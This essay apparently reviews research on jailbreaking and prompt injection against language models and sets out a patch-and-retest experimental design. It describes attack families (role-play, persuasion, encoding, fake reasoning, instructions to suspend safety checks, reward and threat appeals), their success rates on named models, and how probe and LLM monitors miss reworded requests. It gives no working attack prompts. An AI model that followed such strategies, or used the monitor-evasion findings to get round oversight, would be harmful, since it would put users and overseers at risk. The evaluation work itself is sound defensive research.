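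In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built automated red-teaming into safety training. Some earlier work had trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with no attacker adapting to the model as it learned. The team say their method makes a model much more robust to a wide range of attacks, and they claim the best resistance to GCG at the time. Since GCG's strings are meaningless text, resistance to them is weak evidence of resistance to role-play or persuasion. They also compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence worked well everywhere.

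HarmBench also requires developers to keep its test requests out of their training data, so that a defence can't succeed by memorizing particular requests. Wang and colleagues followed this rule, and Peng and colleagues separated their requests in a similar way. But a patch can meet this requirement and still be tested only on attack strategies that were used to train it. Of these patches, ASCoT comes closest to separating the training attacks from the test attacks, because it divides them by date.

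### Old strategies in new words

The more recent Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested how well monitors handle unfamiliar prompts. The monitors check whether a user is asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Most were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The rest were language models instructed to look for such requests.

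The team tested each monitor on two kinds of disguised request and trained the probes on neither. For the first, they applied published jailbreak recipes to a set of harmful requests. For the second, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new narrative around each request and used another model to check that the answer was still harmful. The probe they selected for further work missed 2.41% of the published jailbreaks and 42.46% of the rewritten requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 8.74% and 20.65% respectively. Of the 16 monitors, 14 missed more of the rewritten requests than of the published jailbreaks.

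These monitors failed on unfamiliar wording, and perhaps on stories that hid the request better than the published recipes did. The strategy itself wasn't new, since wrapping a request in a story is among the oldest jailbreak strategies. A developer who tested only with the recipes would have thought the selected probe caught nearly every attack.

Kramár and colleagues originally produced the second set with an attacker modelled on PAIR, which used feedback to revise its prompts. They dropped that attacker because it did not do significantly better than asking for a single rewrite. Most of the attack's success here therefore came from something a capable language model could do on its first try.

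In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both report that prompt injection defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them, as jailbreaking defences do.

### Published attacks on models from 2026

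PAIR, TAP and the persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues catalogued were all public by early 2024, so developers have had years to train against them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested them on three recent Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to confirm it.

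| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion, one prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures are less comparable than the rest because they cover only some request categories, which differ by model. All the rates are far below the 90% that TAP reached against GPT-4 in 2023, but TAP ran for only three rounds here, and the judges and requests were different.

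Fixed templates, such as simple encodings, stock role-play and encyclopedia-style framing, have almost stopped working. Prompts of these general types broke GPT-4 on roughly a third to three quarters of requests in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The table somewhat exaggerates the gap between templates and TAP, because it counts each template as a separate attempt but a whole TAP search, with its many prompts, as one. But even if all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 came from different requests, templates would have worked on only 1% of the 7,826 requests.

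Against both Fable models, a little over half of TAP's successes came in the first of its three rounds. This suggests that many of them didn't depend on learning from refusals, and that rewording strategies the attacker already had was often enough.

Anthropic may have patched the templates and failed to patch the adaptive attacks, but Franco's results can't establish this. The models may resist templates because Anthropic trained on them specifically, or because the models became better at recognizing what a user is asking for. TAP's 5% to 9% success rate could likewise follow heavy training against TAP or none at all. An outsider can't distinguish these explanations from the final success rate alone. The study also tested the models without the filters and monitoring of a production service, where a developer may have put some of its patches.

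The study does establish a minimum level of vulnerability. Attacks that have been public for more than two years still got harmful answers from each of these models without expert guidance. The true level could be higher because the judges reviewed only the responses that an earlier automatic scorer had flagged.

One-shot persuasion almost never worked on Fable 5, but it succeeded 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1. This may be partly because Fable 5 returned an empty reply to many more prompts. But among prompts that got a reply, persuasion's success rate still rose from 0.69% on Fable 5 to 9.50% on Fable 5.1, while TAP's rose much less, from 9.74% to 12.07%.

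If that change is real, a strategy that one release resisted became effective again in the next, and developers can't assume that an old patch still works. But Franco also switched to a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success of both attacks by similar amounts, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. This argument isn't conclusive, because a better attacker could help persuasion much more than it helps TAP. TAP writes several prompts and keeps the best, which can make up for a weak attacker model, whereas a one-shot attack depends entirely on the quality of its single prompt. Franco hasn't run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

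### What people still try

A prompt injection competition gives some evidence about which strategies people still use successfully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Participants planted instructions in emails, code or web pages to make an AI agent do something its user wouldn't want. In nearly every scenario, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

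The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, then checked the list by hand. Inserting fake reasoning for the agent to follow succeeded most often, at 4.3%. Telling the agent to suspend its safety checks succeeded 4.1% of the time, and offering rewards or threatening punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues describe the last two as classic social engineering that researchers discussed long ago, and say they are "still prominent and effective as of today."

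The two old strategies did only slightly better than the 3.2% success rate across the whole competition. Attempts used about four strategies on average, so each strategy's success rate partly reflects the effects of the others. Skilled participants may also have preferred certain strategies, which would raise those strategies' success rates. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strategy soon becomes useless once it is published, especially since developers have a strong incentive to train against well-known ones.

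As with Franco's study, nobody outside the companies knows which of these strategies the developers had tried to patch. A success shows that any patch for that strategy was incomplete, at least in these scenarios, but not whether there was a patch at all. The people in the competition could also change their approach freely, so their success with old strategies doesn't mean an automated attacker would do equally well with them.

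The organizers have since given each company the successful attacks on its models, and they plan further competitions with new scenarios and the latest models. If a company said which of those attacks it had trained on, the next round could come much closer to a before-and-after test. It still wouldn't isolate the effect of the patch, because the participants, scenarios and models would also have changed.

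## Do different strategies exploit the same weakness in the model?

Different strategies do exploit the same weakness to some extent, at least in the small open models that researchers have looked inside. Very different attacks weaken the same internal signal, and defences built from a few attacks also give some protection against others. But detectors trained on some attacks often fail to predict when an unfamiliar one will succeed, so the strategies probably don't all work in exactly the same way.

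The answer affects how much an attacker that only uses supplied strategies can reveal. If role-play, appeals to authority and disguised wording all work by weakening the same signal, an attacker that only uses role-play can still expose the general flaw, and one repair may stop all three. If each strategy has its own cause, success with role-play is little evidence about the others, and developers have to repair each cause separately. In the simple model described earlier, a shared cause would link the chances of success v(s) for different strategies, so a repair that lowered one would lower the others too.

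### What a direction in a model's activations is

Each layer of a language model represents each token in the prompt as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a way of changing the numbers together in fixed proportions.

Some directions are meaningful. For example, researchers can find a direction that points from harmless to harmful by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for many harmless ones. A new prompt's position along this direction roughly measures how strongly the model represents the request as harmful.

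Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so a similarity of 0.5 is very unlikely to be chance. But the fraction of one direction's squared length that lies along the other is the square of the similarity, so at 0.5 it is only a quarter.

### A signal that four attacks weaken

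Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Yu, Do and colleagues called this direction the refusal feature and asked whether jailbreaks act on it (*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, 2025). They used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with PAIR, GCG, a fixed set of human-written templates, and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves handwritten prompts.

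For the successful prompts, the team measured how the attack had moved the activations away from those of the original request. In all three models, all four attacks moved them toward the harmless end of the refusal feature, by much more than chance would explain. GCG is the most surprising case, because its strings are meaningless, yet they weaken the same signal as PAIR's stories and arguments.

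The team then reran the successful prompts while holding the signal at its average level for the original requests. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks without visibly lowering the quality of the models' answers. The attacks therefore seem to depend on the signal being weak, which a correlation alone could not show.

Strategies that all weaken the model's refusal signal may do so for different reasons. A fictional scene and a meaningless string, for example, could weaken it through quite different steps in the model. Even if artificially restoring the signal made the model refuse in both cases, that wouldn't show that the two strategies exploit the same weakness. A patch that teaches the model to recognize harmful role-play might repair the step that the fictional scene exploits and leave the other unchanged.

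### Training a model to manage without the signal

If many attacks depend on weakening one signal, a model that can refuse without that signal should resist many of them. Yu and colleagues tested this with Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT), which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while intermittently removing the signal. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to refuse using the same data, but left the signal in place. The table gives success rates averaged over three automatic judges.

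| Model and training | No attack | PAIR | GCG | AutoDAN | Human-written templates | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4% | 29.9% | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary training | 4.9% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1% | 69.7% | 63.5% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary training | 13.5% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
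| ReFAT | 5.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7% | 38.4% | 61.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary training | 5.1% | 29.5% | 54.7% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| ReFAT | 5.2% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate by 60% to 80%, although the training didn't involve running PAIR or any of the other attacks. This is better evidence of a shared weakness than the result from the patched GPT-3.5 discussed earlier, which was trained on prompts much like PAIR's. The ReFAT models complied with harmless requests that merely sound risky about as often as the copies with ordinary training, so the drop didn't come from refusing everything.

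Against the human-written templates, however, Gemma did no better with ReFAT than with ordinary training, and Llama improved by less than two points.

Some of the remaining successes may depend on something other than this signal. On the original Llama, removing the signal directly worked far better than PAIR or GCG. After ReFAT, both attacks did slightly better than removing the signal. The differences are small, and the judges counted 7.6% of unmodified requests as successes, so the rates alone are weak evidence. But the team found GCG prompts that still jailbroke the trained Llama by getting it to answer in Italian or slang. They suspect that the requests used to locate the signal were too similar in language and style. More varied requests might fix this, or other languages might expose a separate weakness.

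The same comparison includes Mazeika and colleagues' method, which trains a model on GCG's strings. If GCG and PAIR exploited exactly the same flaw, this training should protect against both. On Mistral, compared with ordinary training, it cut GCG's success rate from 57.5% to 22.7%, but PAIR's only from 43.4% to 39.5%. On Llama, however, PAIR's rate fell by more than GCG's. Training against GCG evidently helps against PAIR in some models but hardly at all in others.

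### Blocking one attack with another's direction

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four now old models (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B). For each type that worked well, they calculated the average change it made to the model's activations. The directions of these changes mostly had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so the attacks had a good deal in common but also differed substantially.

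The researchers then took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted one attack's direction from the activations while the model answered. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every direction on every model, and to below 5% for most. Subtracting GCG's direction stopped every attack on the three models where the team tried it. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left between 57% and 71% of the attacks working, so noise accounts for some but not most of the effect.

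The random-direction control doesn't rule out that the subtracted direction simply makes the model more willing to comply. Subtracting such a direction should produce refusals however each attack worked, so the result supports a shared final step more than a shared cause. Ball and colleagues also found that effective jailbreaks lowered the internal measure of harmfulness in most of the models, but more effective attacks didn't clearly go with larger drops. If that measure alone decided the outcome, the size of the drop should have been closely related to the attack's effectiveness.

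### Features chosen from five attacks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Apple and ETH Zurich, went further by testing a defence against held-out attacks and measuring its side effects. The defence, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many separate features. The team compared the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak template, looked for features that the template changed consistently, and pushed those features back toward their normal levels while the model ran.

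The features were chosen using five templates. Four ask the model to play an unrestricted character or pretend to be in an unrestricted mode, and the fifth asks for an encyclopedia article. The held-out attacks mostly used other strategies. One hides the request among examples in a data format, another splits up sensitive words, and five use persuasion techniques, including the logical appeals and authority endorsements that also appear in PAIR's templates. The features still helped against persuasion, which suggests that role-play and persuasion have something in common inside the model.

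They did help on the held-out attacks, where CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than a simpler method in all four models tested. The simpler method subtracts one average direction, much as Ball and colleagues did in their experiment. The team also tested both defences against PAIR. Their safety score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the judges found no harmful help in any answer. They measured usefulness by scoring the models on general knowledge, following instructions and fluency, and limited how far any of the three scores could fall.

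| Model attacked by PAIR | No defence | CC-Delta, loss up to 0.10 | CC-Delta, loss up to 0.25 | Simpler method, loss up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.296 | 0.675 | 0.484 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.194 | 0.252 | 0.341 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.667 | 0.183 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.364 | 0.629 | 0.275 |

When the loss of usefulness was kept small, CC-Delta raised the safety score by only 0.06 to 0.19, and PAIR still got plenty of harmful help. With no limit on the loss, safety came close to 1, but usefulness fell to less than half its original level on Llama and both Gemma models. A model that can't write a coherent answer can't give a harmful one, so those near-perfect scores are weak evidence about shared causes. It also isn't clear whether PAIR wrote new prompts for each defended model or the team reused older ones.

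On Llama, the simpler method barely improved safety against PAIR until a much larger loss of usefulness was allowed. This casts some doubt on how specific the effect in the earlier steering experiment was, since an average direction may block many attacks partly by disrupting the model in general.

The number of features that must be changed to protect the model can't be used to count its weaknesses, because that number depends on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. Effective protection required changing tens to hundreds of features, but Assogba and colleagues show that, for any fixed setting, changing them all is mathematically the same as adding one fixed vector to the activations.

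Their feature list also fits the idea that jailbreaks suppress a warning signal. The jailbreak templates weakened all 25 top-ranked features in Llama, and 19 of them disappeared. The meaning of these features is much less clear. The automatic description of the top one is about legal limits on speech, but others mention musicians and health drinks, and the team found it hard to explain the model's behaviour from these descriptions.

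### Prompts that work on several models

Different models might also share a weakness. Chao and colleagues sent the PAIR prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4 or Vicuna, unchanged, to other models. They did the same with GCG strings written against Vicuna. The first column of figures repeats PAIR's direct success rates for comparison.

| Model receiving the prompts | PAIR, direct attack | PAIR prompts from GPT-4 | PAIR prompts from Vicuna | GCG strings from Vicuna |
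|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 71% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | 27% | 4% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" suggests that PAIR's prompts transfer because they rely on meaning, and so target similar vulnerabilities in models with similar training data. But Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Gemini may just have been easy to break, since the prompts hardly ever worked on the models that resisted direct attacks.

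Weak targets can't be the whole explanation. PAIR needed an average of 33 queries to break GPT-3.5 even when it succeeded, yet a single prompt that had already broken GPT-4 worked 65% of the time, so the reused prompts were much better than PAIR's typical attempts. Some of that advantage could come from selection, because the requests that GPT-4 had answered were probably easier to get other models to answer too. The team could have checked this by taking prompts that had failed on GPT-4 for the same requests and sending them to the other models. If those worked nearly as often, we could infer little from a prompt's success on GPT-4 about which other models it would break.

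Gemini may have had weaknesses of its own that PAIR could only find by attacking it. It was easier to break than GPT-3.5 when PAIR attacked each model directly, but harder to break with prompts found against other models. Differences in prompt strength and model resistance alone don't explain this, though they would explain why prompts found against GPT-4 worked on Vicuna much more often than the reverse.

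Similar training data would help explain why models share vulnerabilities, so it isn't really a competing explanation. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on shared ChatGPT conversations, which may have given it some of GPT-3.5's behavior. But this version of Vicuna was built on Llama 2, and the prompts found by attacking it worked on Meta's chat version of Llama 2 only 1% of the time. Two models can therefore share their pre-training and still differ greatly in which prompts break them, presumably because of their later safety training.

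These results also can't show whether different strategies work for the same reason. Most of PAIR's successful jailbreaks against Vicuna came from the role-playing template, so their transfer to other models mainly shows that role-play worked on those models too. Each model could still have had a separate weakness to appeals to authority.

### Detectors that fail on unfamiliar attacks

The main evidence for separate causes comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes to predict whether a prompt would succeed, using the model's activations before it had written anything. When tested on the same kinds of attack they were trained on, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at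 least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

Next, the researchers took the ten most successful attacks on each model, trained probes on nine of them and tested the probes on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. This was true of both linear probes, which look for one direction, and more flexible ones. The probes did consistently better on the held-out attack only for Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

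This is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-signal theory. If a single signal decided whether the model refused, a probe should learn it from nine attacks and be able to use it on the tenth. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but they acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

The probes might also have failed for more ordinary reasons. On some models, they had few successful attacks to train on. The best attack on Llama-3.2-3B worked on 14% of requests, or about 42 out of 300. On Ministral the best attack worked more than 90% of the time, and the probes may have generalized better there simply because they had more successes to train on. A new attack could also shift every prompt's score in the same direction, so that a probe classifies every prompt as a success even though it still ranks the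 likelier ones higher. Measuring the ranking as well as the accuracy would distinguish this from a complete failure to tell which prompts succeed.

Kramár and colleagues' newer probes for Gemini also performed poorly on unfamiliar prompts, but these probes detect harmful requests and don't predict whether a jailbreak will work.

The conflicting results are easier to reconcile if attacks reach a common step in different ways. Yu and colleagues examined prompts that had succeeded and found the refusal signal weakened on average. The probes were tested on a harder task, distinguishing successful prompts from failed ones within an attack that was not in their training data. A weakened signal could be necessary for most jailbreaks, while other features, specific to each attack, determine which requests succeed.

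On this view, a successful role-play attack is some evidence that the target relies too heavily on one signal, and fixing that weakness could help against strategies that the attacker's prompt didn't include. But the success is poor evidence of how often those other strategies would work. None of the studies that looked at activations used a current commercial model, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. Fixing how a commercial model uses the signal also wouldn't fix weaknesses in any separate filter.

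## How should a patch-and-retest experiment be run?

A patch-and-retest experiment needs a patched target, an unpatched copy of it, and an attacker that starts from scratch on both with several sets of instructions. Re-running an attack on a patched model, as Wang and colleagues did with PAIR, shows how often the attack still works. If the attack fails, the target may have become hard to break, or the attacker may have run out of strategies. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenter has to leave some effective strategies unpatched and see whether the attacker finds them.

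### The steps in order

1. List the strategies that the attacker's instructions name or illustrate, add other published ones, and sort them all into families.
2. Hold out at least one whole family, and delete any mention of it from the attacker's standard instructions.
3. Patch the target against the other families.
4. Check that the patched target refuses newly written prompts of the patched types and still answers harmless requests that look like attacks.
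5. Run the attack from scratch on the patched target and on the unpatched copy.
6. Have people label every success by strategy, without telling them which target or instructions it came from.

For the first step, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, list seven families of jailbreaks: fiction and impersonation, persuasion, claiming special privileges, overloading the model's attention, encoding and disguise, conflicting goals, and planting misleading material in the conversation. They built the list from earlier classifications and refined it using 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model. The list also has to be recent, because small or outdated collections miss newer techniques, according to *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduced 30 published attacks and tested them on ten models.

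The experiment should hold out a whole family of related strategies rather than a single one. An attacker given logical appeals can easily arrive at appeals to authority, and a patch against one may partly block the other. Any one family may be unusually easy or hard to discover, so it would be better to repeat the experiment with a different family held out, although each repetition requires a new patch.

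The unpatched copy should get the same extra training as the patched one, minus the attack prompts. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the patch with the effect of further training in general. The new prompts in step 4 must also succeed on the unpatched copy, because a prompt that never worked can't show that the patch did anything.

Step 6 probably still needs people. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the techniques in 91 successful conversations. On average, it found 22% of the technique families that human annotators had assigned, and 26% when it was given the full classification. This was somewhat harder than ordinary labelling, because GPT-5 didn't see the model's final reply and had to predict which techniques would work. Most of the conversations combined several techniques, so labellers need to be able to assign more than one.

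The blinding can follow Mehrotra and colleagues. For most of their targets, they put the prompts and responses from every combination of target and attack into one file, with each entry identified only by a code and the original request. A prompt that closely copies a worked example could still reveal its origin to an attentive labeller. Different people should decide whether each response is harmful, without seeing the attack prompt. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges, saw only the original request and the response.

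### Two targets and four attacker prompts

The attacker runs against each target with four versions of its instructions, which makes eight conditions.

| Attacker's prompt | Strategies it names | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All the patched ones | At least one for each |
| Bare | None | None |
| Held-out | Only the held-out ones | At least one for each |
| Dummy | None | Same number, length and layout as the standard ones, but with no persuasive strategy |

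The bare and dummy prompts must also leave out incidental hints, such as the one in PAIR's sample self-assessment. The held-out prompt is a deliberate exception to the rule that the attacker's prompt never mentions the held-out strategies. It tests whether the attacker can exploit those strategies when its prompt includes them.

Each comparison isolates something different:

- Standard against dummy, on the unpatched target, measures how much the supplied strategies help. Both prompts show the attacker the same format.
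- Dummy against bare measures how much the format helps by itself, which the PAIR and TAP ablations couldn't show.
- The standard prompt on the two targets measures what the patch does to the attack as people normally run it. The result on the patched target is the residual success rate.
- The held-out prompt on the two targets measures whether the patch also protects against strategies that it didn't cover.
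- Held-out against standard, on the patched target, shows whether the attacker is missing a weakness that it could exploit.
- Bare against standard, on the patched target, shows whether the old advice has become a handicap, as extra suggestions sometimes were for PAIR and TAP.

Everything except the patch has to stay the same, including the requests, attacker model, number of queries, judge and randomness settings. Chouldechova and colleagues compare careless use of success rates to a medical study that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 had a similar problem, because the attacker model changed along with the target.

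The next table relates the possible results to the three claims behind the worry: that the attack needs its supplied strategies, that it finds no others, and that it fails once developers patch against them.

| Result | What it means for the claims |
|---|---|
| Unpatched target: the standard prompt often succeeds, the dummy prompt almost never | The attack needs its supplied strategies. |
| Unpatched target: both succeed about equally often | The attack doesn't need them in its prompt, though it may know them from training. |
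| Both targets, standard prompt: every success uses a patched strategy | This supports the claim that the attack finds nothing else. |
| Patched target, standard prompt: a substantial number of successes use other strategies | The attack does find something else, and it survives the patch. |
| Patched target: the standard prompt almost never succeeds, the held-out prompt often does | The attack fails after the patch, although the target is still vulnerable. |
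| Patched target: neither succeeds, though the held-out prompt worked on the unpatched copy | The attack fails after the patch, probably because the patch protects more widely than intended. |
| Held-out prompt: almost no successes on either target | The held-out strategies were too weak to show whether the patched target is still vulnerable. |
| Patched target, standard prompt: many successes with patched strategies | The patch doesn't work, so the third claim remains untested. |

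### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer patches a model against attacks that use fiction or persuasion, and leaves attacks that use encoding or conflicting goals unpatched for comparison. The patched model refuses all 300 newly written attack prompts that use the patched strategies. It also refuses 9 of 300 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 7 for the unpatched copy, so it hasn't started refusing everything. The attacker then gets up to 90 queries for each of 200 harmful requests in every condition, and people confirm the successes.

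| Attacker's prompt | Unpatched target | Patched target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150 (75%) | 24 (12%) |
| Bare | 118 (59%) | 30 (15%) |
| Held-out | 96 (48%) | 84 (42%) |
| Dummy | 122 (61%) | 28 (14%) |

On the unpatched target, the attacker's success rate is 14 points higher with the standard prompt than with the dummy prompt. The formula used earlier for the PAIR and TAP ablations gives a 95% interval of 5 to 23 points, so the supplied strategies help. But the attacker still succeeds on 61% of requests without them, which is strong evidence that it doesn't need them. The dummy and bare prompts differ by 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

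The patch cuts the standard attack's success rate from 75% to 12%. It cuts the held-out attack's rate by only 6 points, with an interval from −4 to 16, so it gives little or no protection against the strategies it didn't cover. A certifier who saw only the 12% might approve the model, even though the same attacker can still break it on 42% of requests when given the held-out prompt.

The labels show what the attacker found without being told. Of the 24 successes with the standard prompt on the patched target, 14 used fiction or persuasion and 10 used something else. When each of the 200 plain requests was sent 90 times, only one ever succeeded, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain those 10. This control matters when the numbers are small, because some attempts succeed without any technique. In Giarrusso and colleagues' data, participants who used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110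 conversations.

The attack therefore doesn't need its hints, and it sometimes finds other strategies. But it loses most of its success after the patch, even though many weaknesses remain. In this case, the first claim is wrong and the third is largely right, which a single success rate could not have shown.

The 14 successes with patched strategies are consistent with zero successes on 300 new prompts. After no successes in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is about 3% for 100 trials and 1% for 300. An attacker that succeeds on 1% of its attempts would break about 60% of requests within 90 queries, if the attempts are independent. The check in step 4 can therefore expose a bad patch, but a patch that passes may still fail under a long search.

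Sample size also limits the comparisons between prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. Detecting the gap between 75% and 61% takes about 170. Detecting the gap between 12% and 15% takes about 2,000, so the example can't show whether the old advice hurt the attacker on the patched target. Using the same requests in every condition and comparing them one by one would usually reduce these numbers. Running the attack again on the same 200 requests would average out some of the attacker's randomness, but it wouldn't make those requests more representative.

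### Replaying old prompts is not re-running the attack

The published tests of PAIR against defences show that a static replay can easily be mistaken for a re-run attack. Chao and colleagues first collected prompts by attacking undefended models, then sent those prompts to the same models defended by either SmoothLLM or a perplexity filter. In these tests, SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt, randomly changed 10% of the characters, and combined the results. The perplexity filter blocked improbable text.

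| Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 0% | 3% |

Chao and colleagues state that they tested the defences "statically". The fall from 88% to 39% on Vicuna measures how many old prompts survived random changes to their characters. The attacker never saw a response from the defended model, so the figure doesn't show how well a fresh attack would do. An attacker that saw those responses could have learned, for example, to repeat the important parts of a prompt so that a few damaged characters mattered less.

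The two kinds of test can give very different results. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) states that the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the defences' designers had reported almost no failures.

Replay is still worth doing alongside the re-run attack. It takes little effort, a real attacker can keep a file of old prompts, and replay can expose holes that a fresh attack misses, as it did in Wang and colleagues' filter.

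### How judges distort the comparison

The judge that scores the replies must not also be part of the patch. Wang and colleagues graded replies by hand because a defence that uses the judge as a filter gets a perfect score "by construction", and they note that existing benchmarks had no rule against this. They considered a separate automatic judge that developers could consult only a limited number of times, but saw no good way to limit or track that access. Training a patch on the judge's verdicts causes a milder version of the same problem, because the target can learn to produce replies that the judge passes without becoming safer.

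An independent judge can also make a patch look better than it is. Llama Guard, the judge used for PAIR, missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in the PAIR paper's own check. If it misses each jailbreak independently, it has about a 2% chance (0.47⁵) of missing all five that an unpatched target produces during a search, but a 47% chance of missing the only one that a patched target produces. A patch that reduced the share of requests jailbroken from 80% to 20% would then appear to reduce it from about 78% to 11%. Letting the attacker continue after its first success would give the judge more chances to catch a jailbreak, but only on targets that fail repeatedly.

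False alarms have the opposite effect. If a judge wrongly counts ten requests as broken on each target, 160 apparent successes on the unpatched target include 150 real ones, or 94%. On the patched target, 24 apparent successes include 14 real ones, or 58%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the success rate by this share, called the judge's precision. The experimenter has to measure precision separately for each target, because applying the unpatched target's 94% to the patched one would leave most of the false alarms in the patched target's success rate.

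The same study suggests that these errors can be very large. People labelled 6,642 responses, from five attacks on four open models, that one automatic judge had accepted as harmful. By the study's counts, they agreed with the judge on only 1,437, about 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement, but it also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common, which fits the counts. The accuracy of four other judges varied with the attack, the target model and the topic, and was often close to chance. A patch can change how a model writes, so a judge that works well on the unpatched copy may do worse on the patched one. People should therefore check a sample from every condition, including responses that the judge rejected. The study labelled only accepted responses, so it can't show how many real jailbreaks the first judge missed.

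A poor evaluator can ruin the attack itself, because its output determines which prompts get improved and when the attack stops. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's GPT-4 evaluator with weaker ones and used GPT-4 to score the final results each time.

| TAP's evaluator | Requests broken on GPT-4-Turbo | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 |
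| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and the phrase check wrongly scored responses as successful jailbreaks, which ended the search early. The 4% success rate alone would have made GPT-4-Turbo look very hard to break. A patch could cause the same failure if it taught the target to give polite, useless answers that the evaluator scores as successes. A low query count alongside a low success rate is a good warning sign, because an attack on a harder target should normally take more queries. The experimenter can avoid the problem by running every search to its full length, saving all the responses and scoring them afterwards. This takes more queries, but it also shows which strategies would have worked after the first successful one.

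The scoring judge should also be separate from the evaluator. If one model picks the most harmful-looking response out of 90 and then scores it, it will tend to pick a response it wrongly considers harmful and repeat that mistake in the score. Chouldechova and colleagues treat using one model for both jobs and using separate models as two different measurements, even when everything else about the attack is the same.

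### How many queries should the attacker get?

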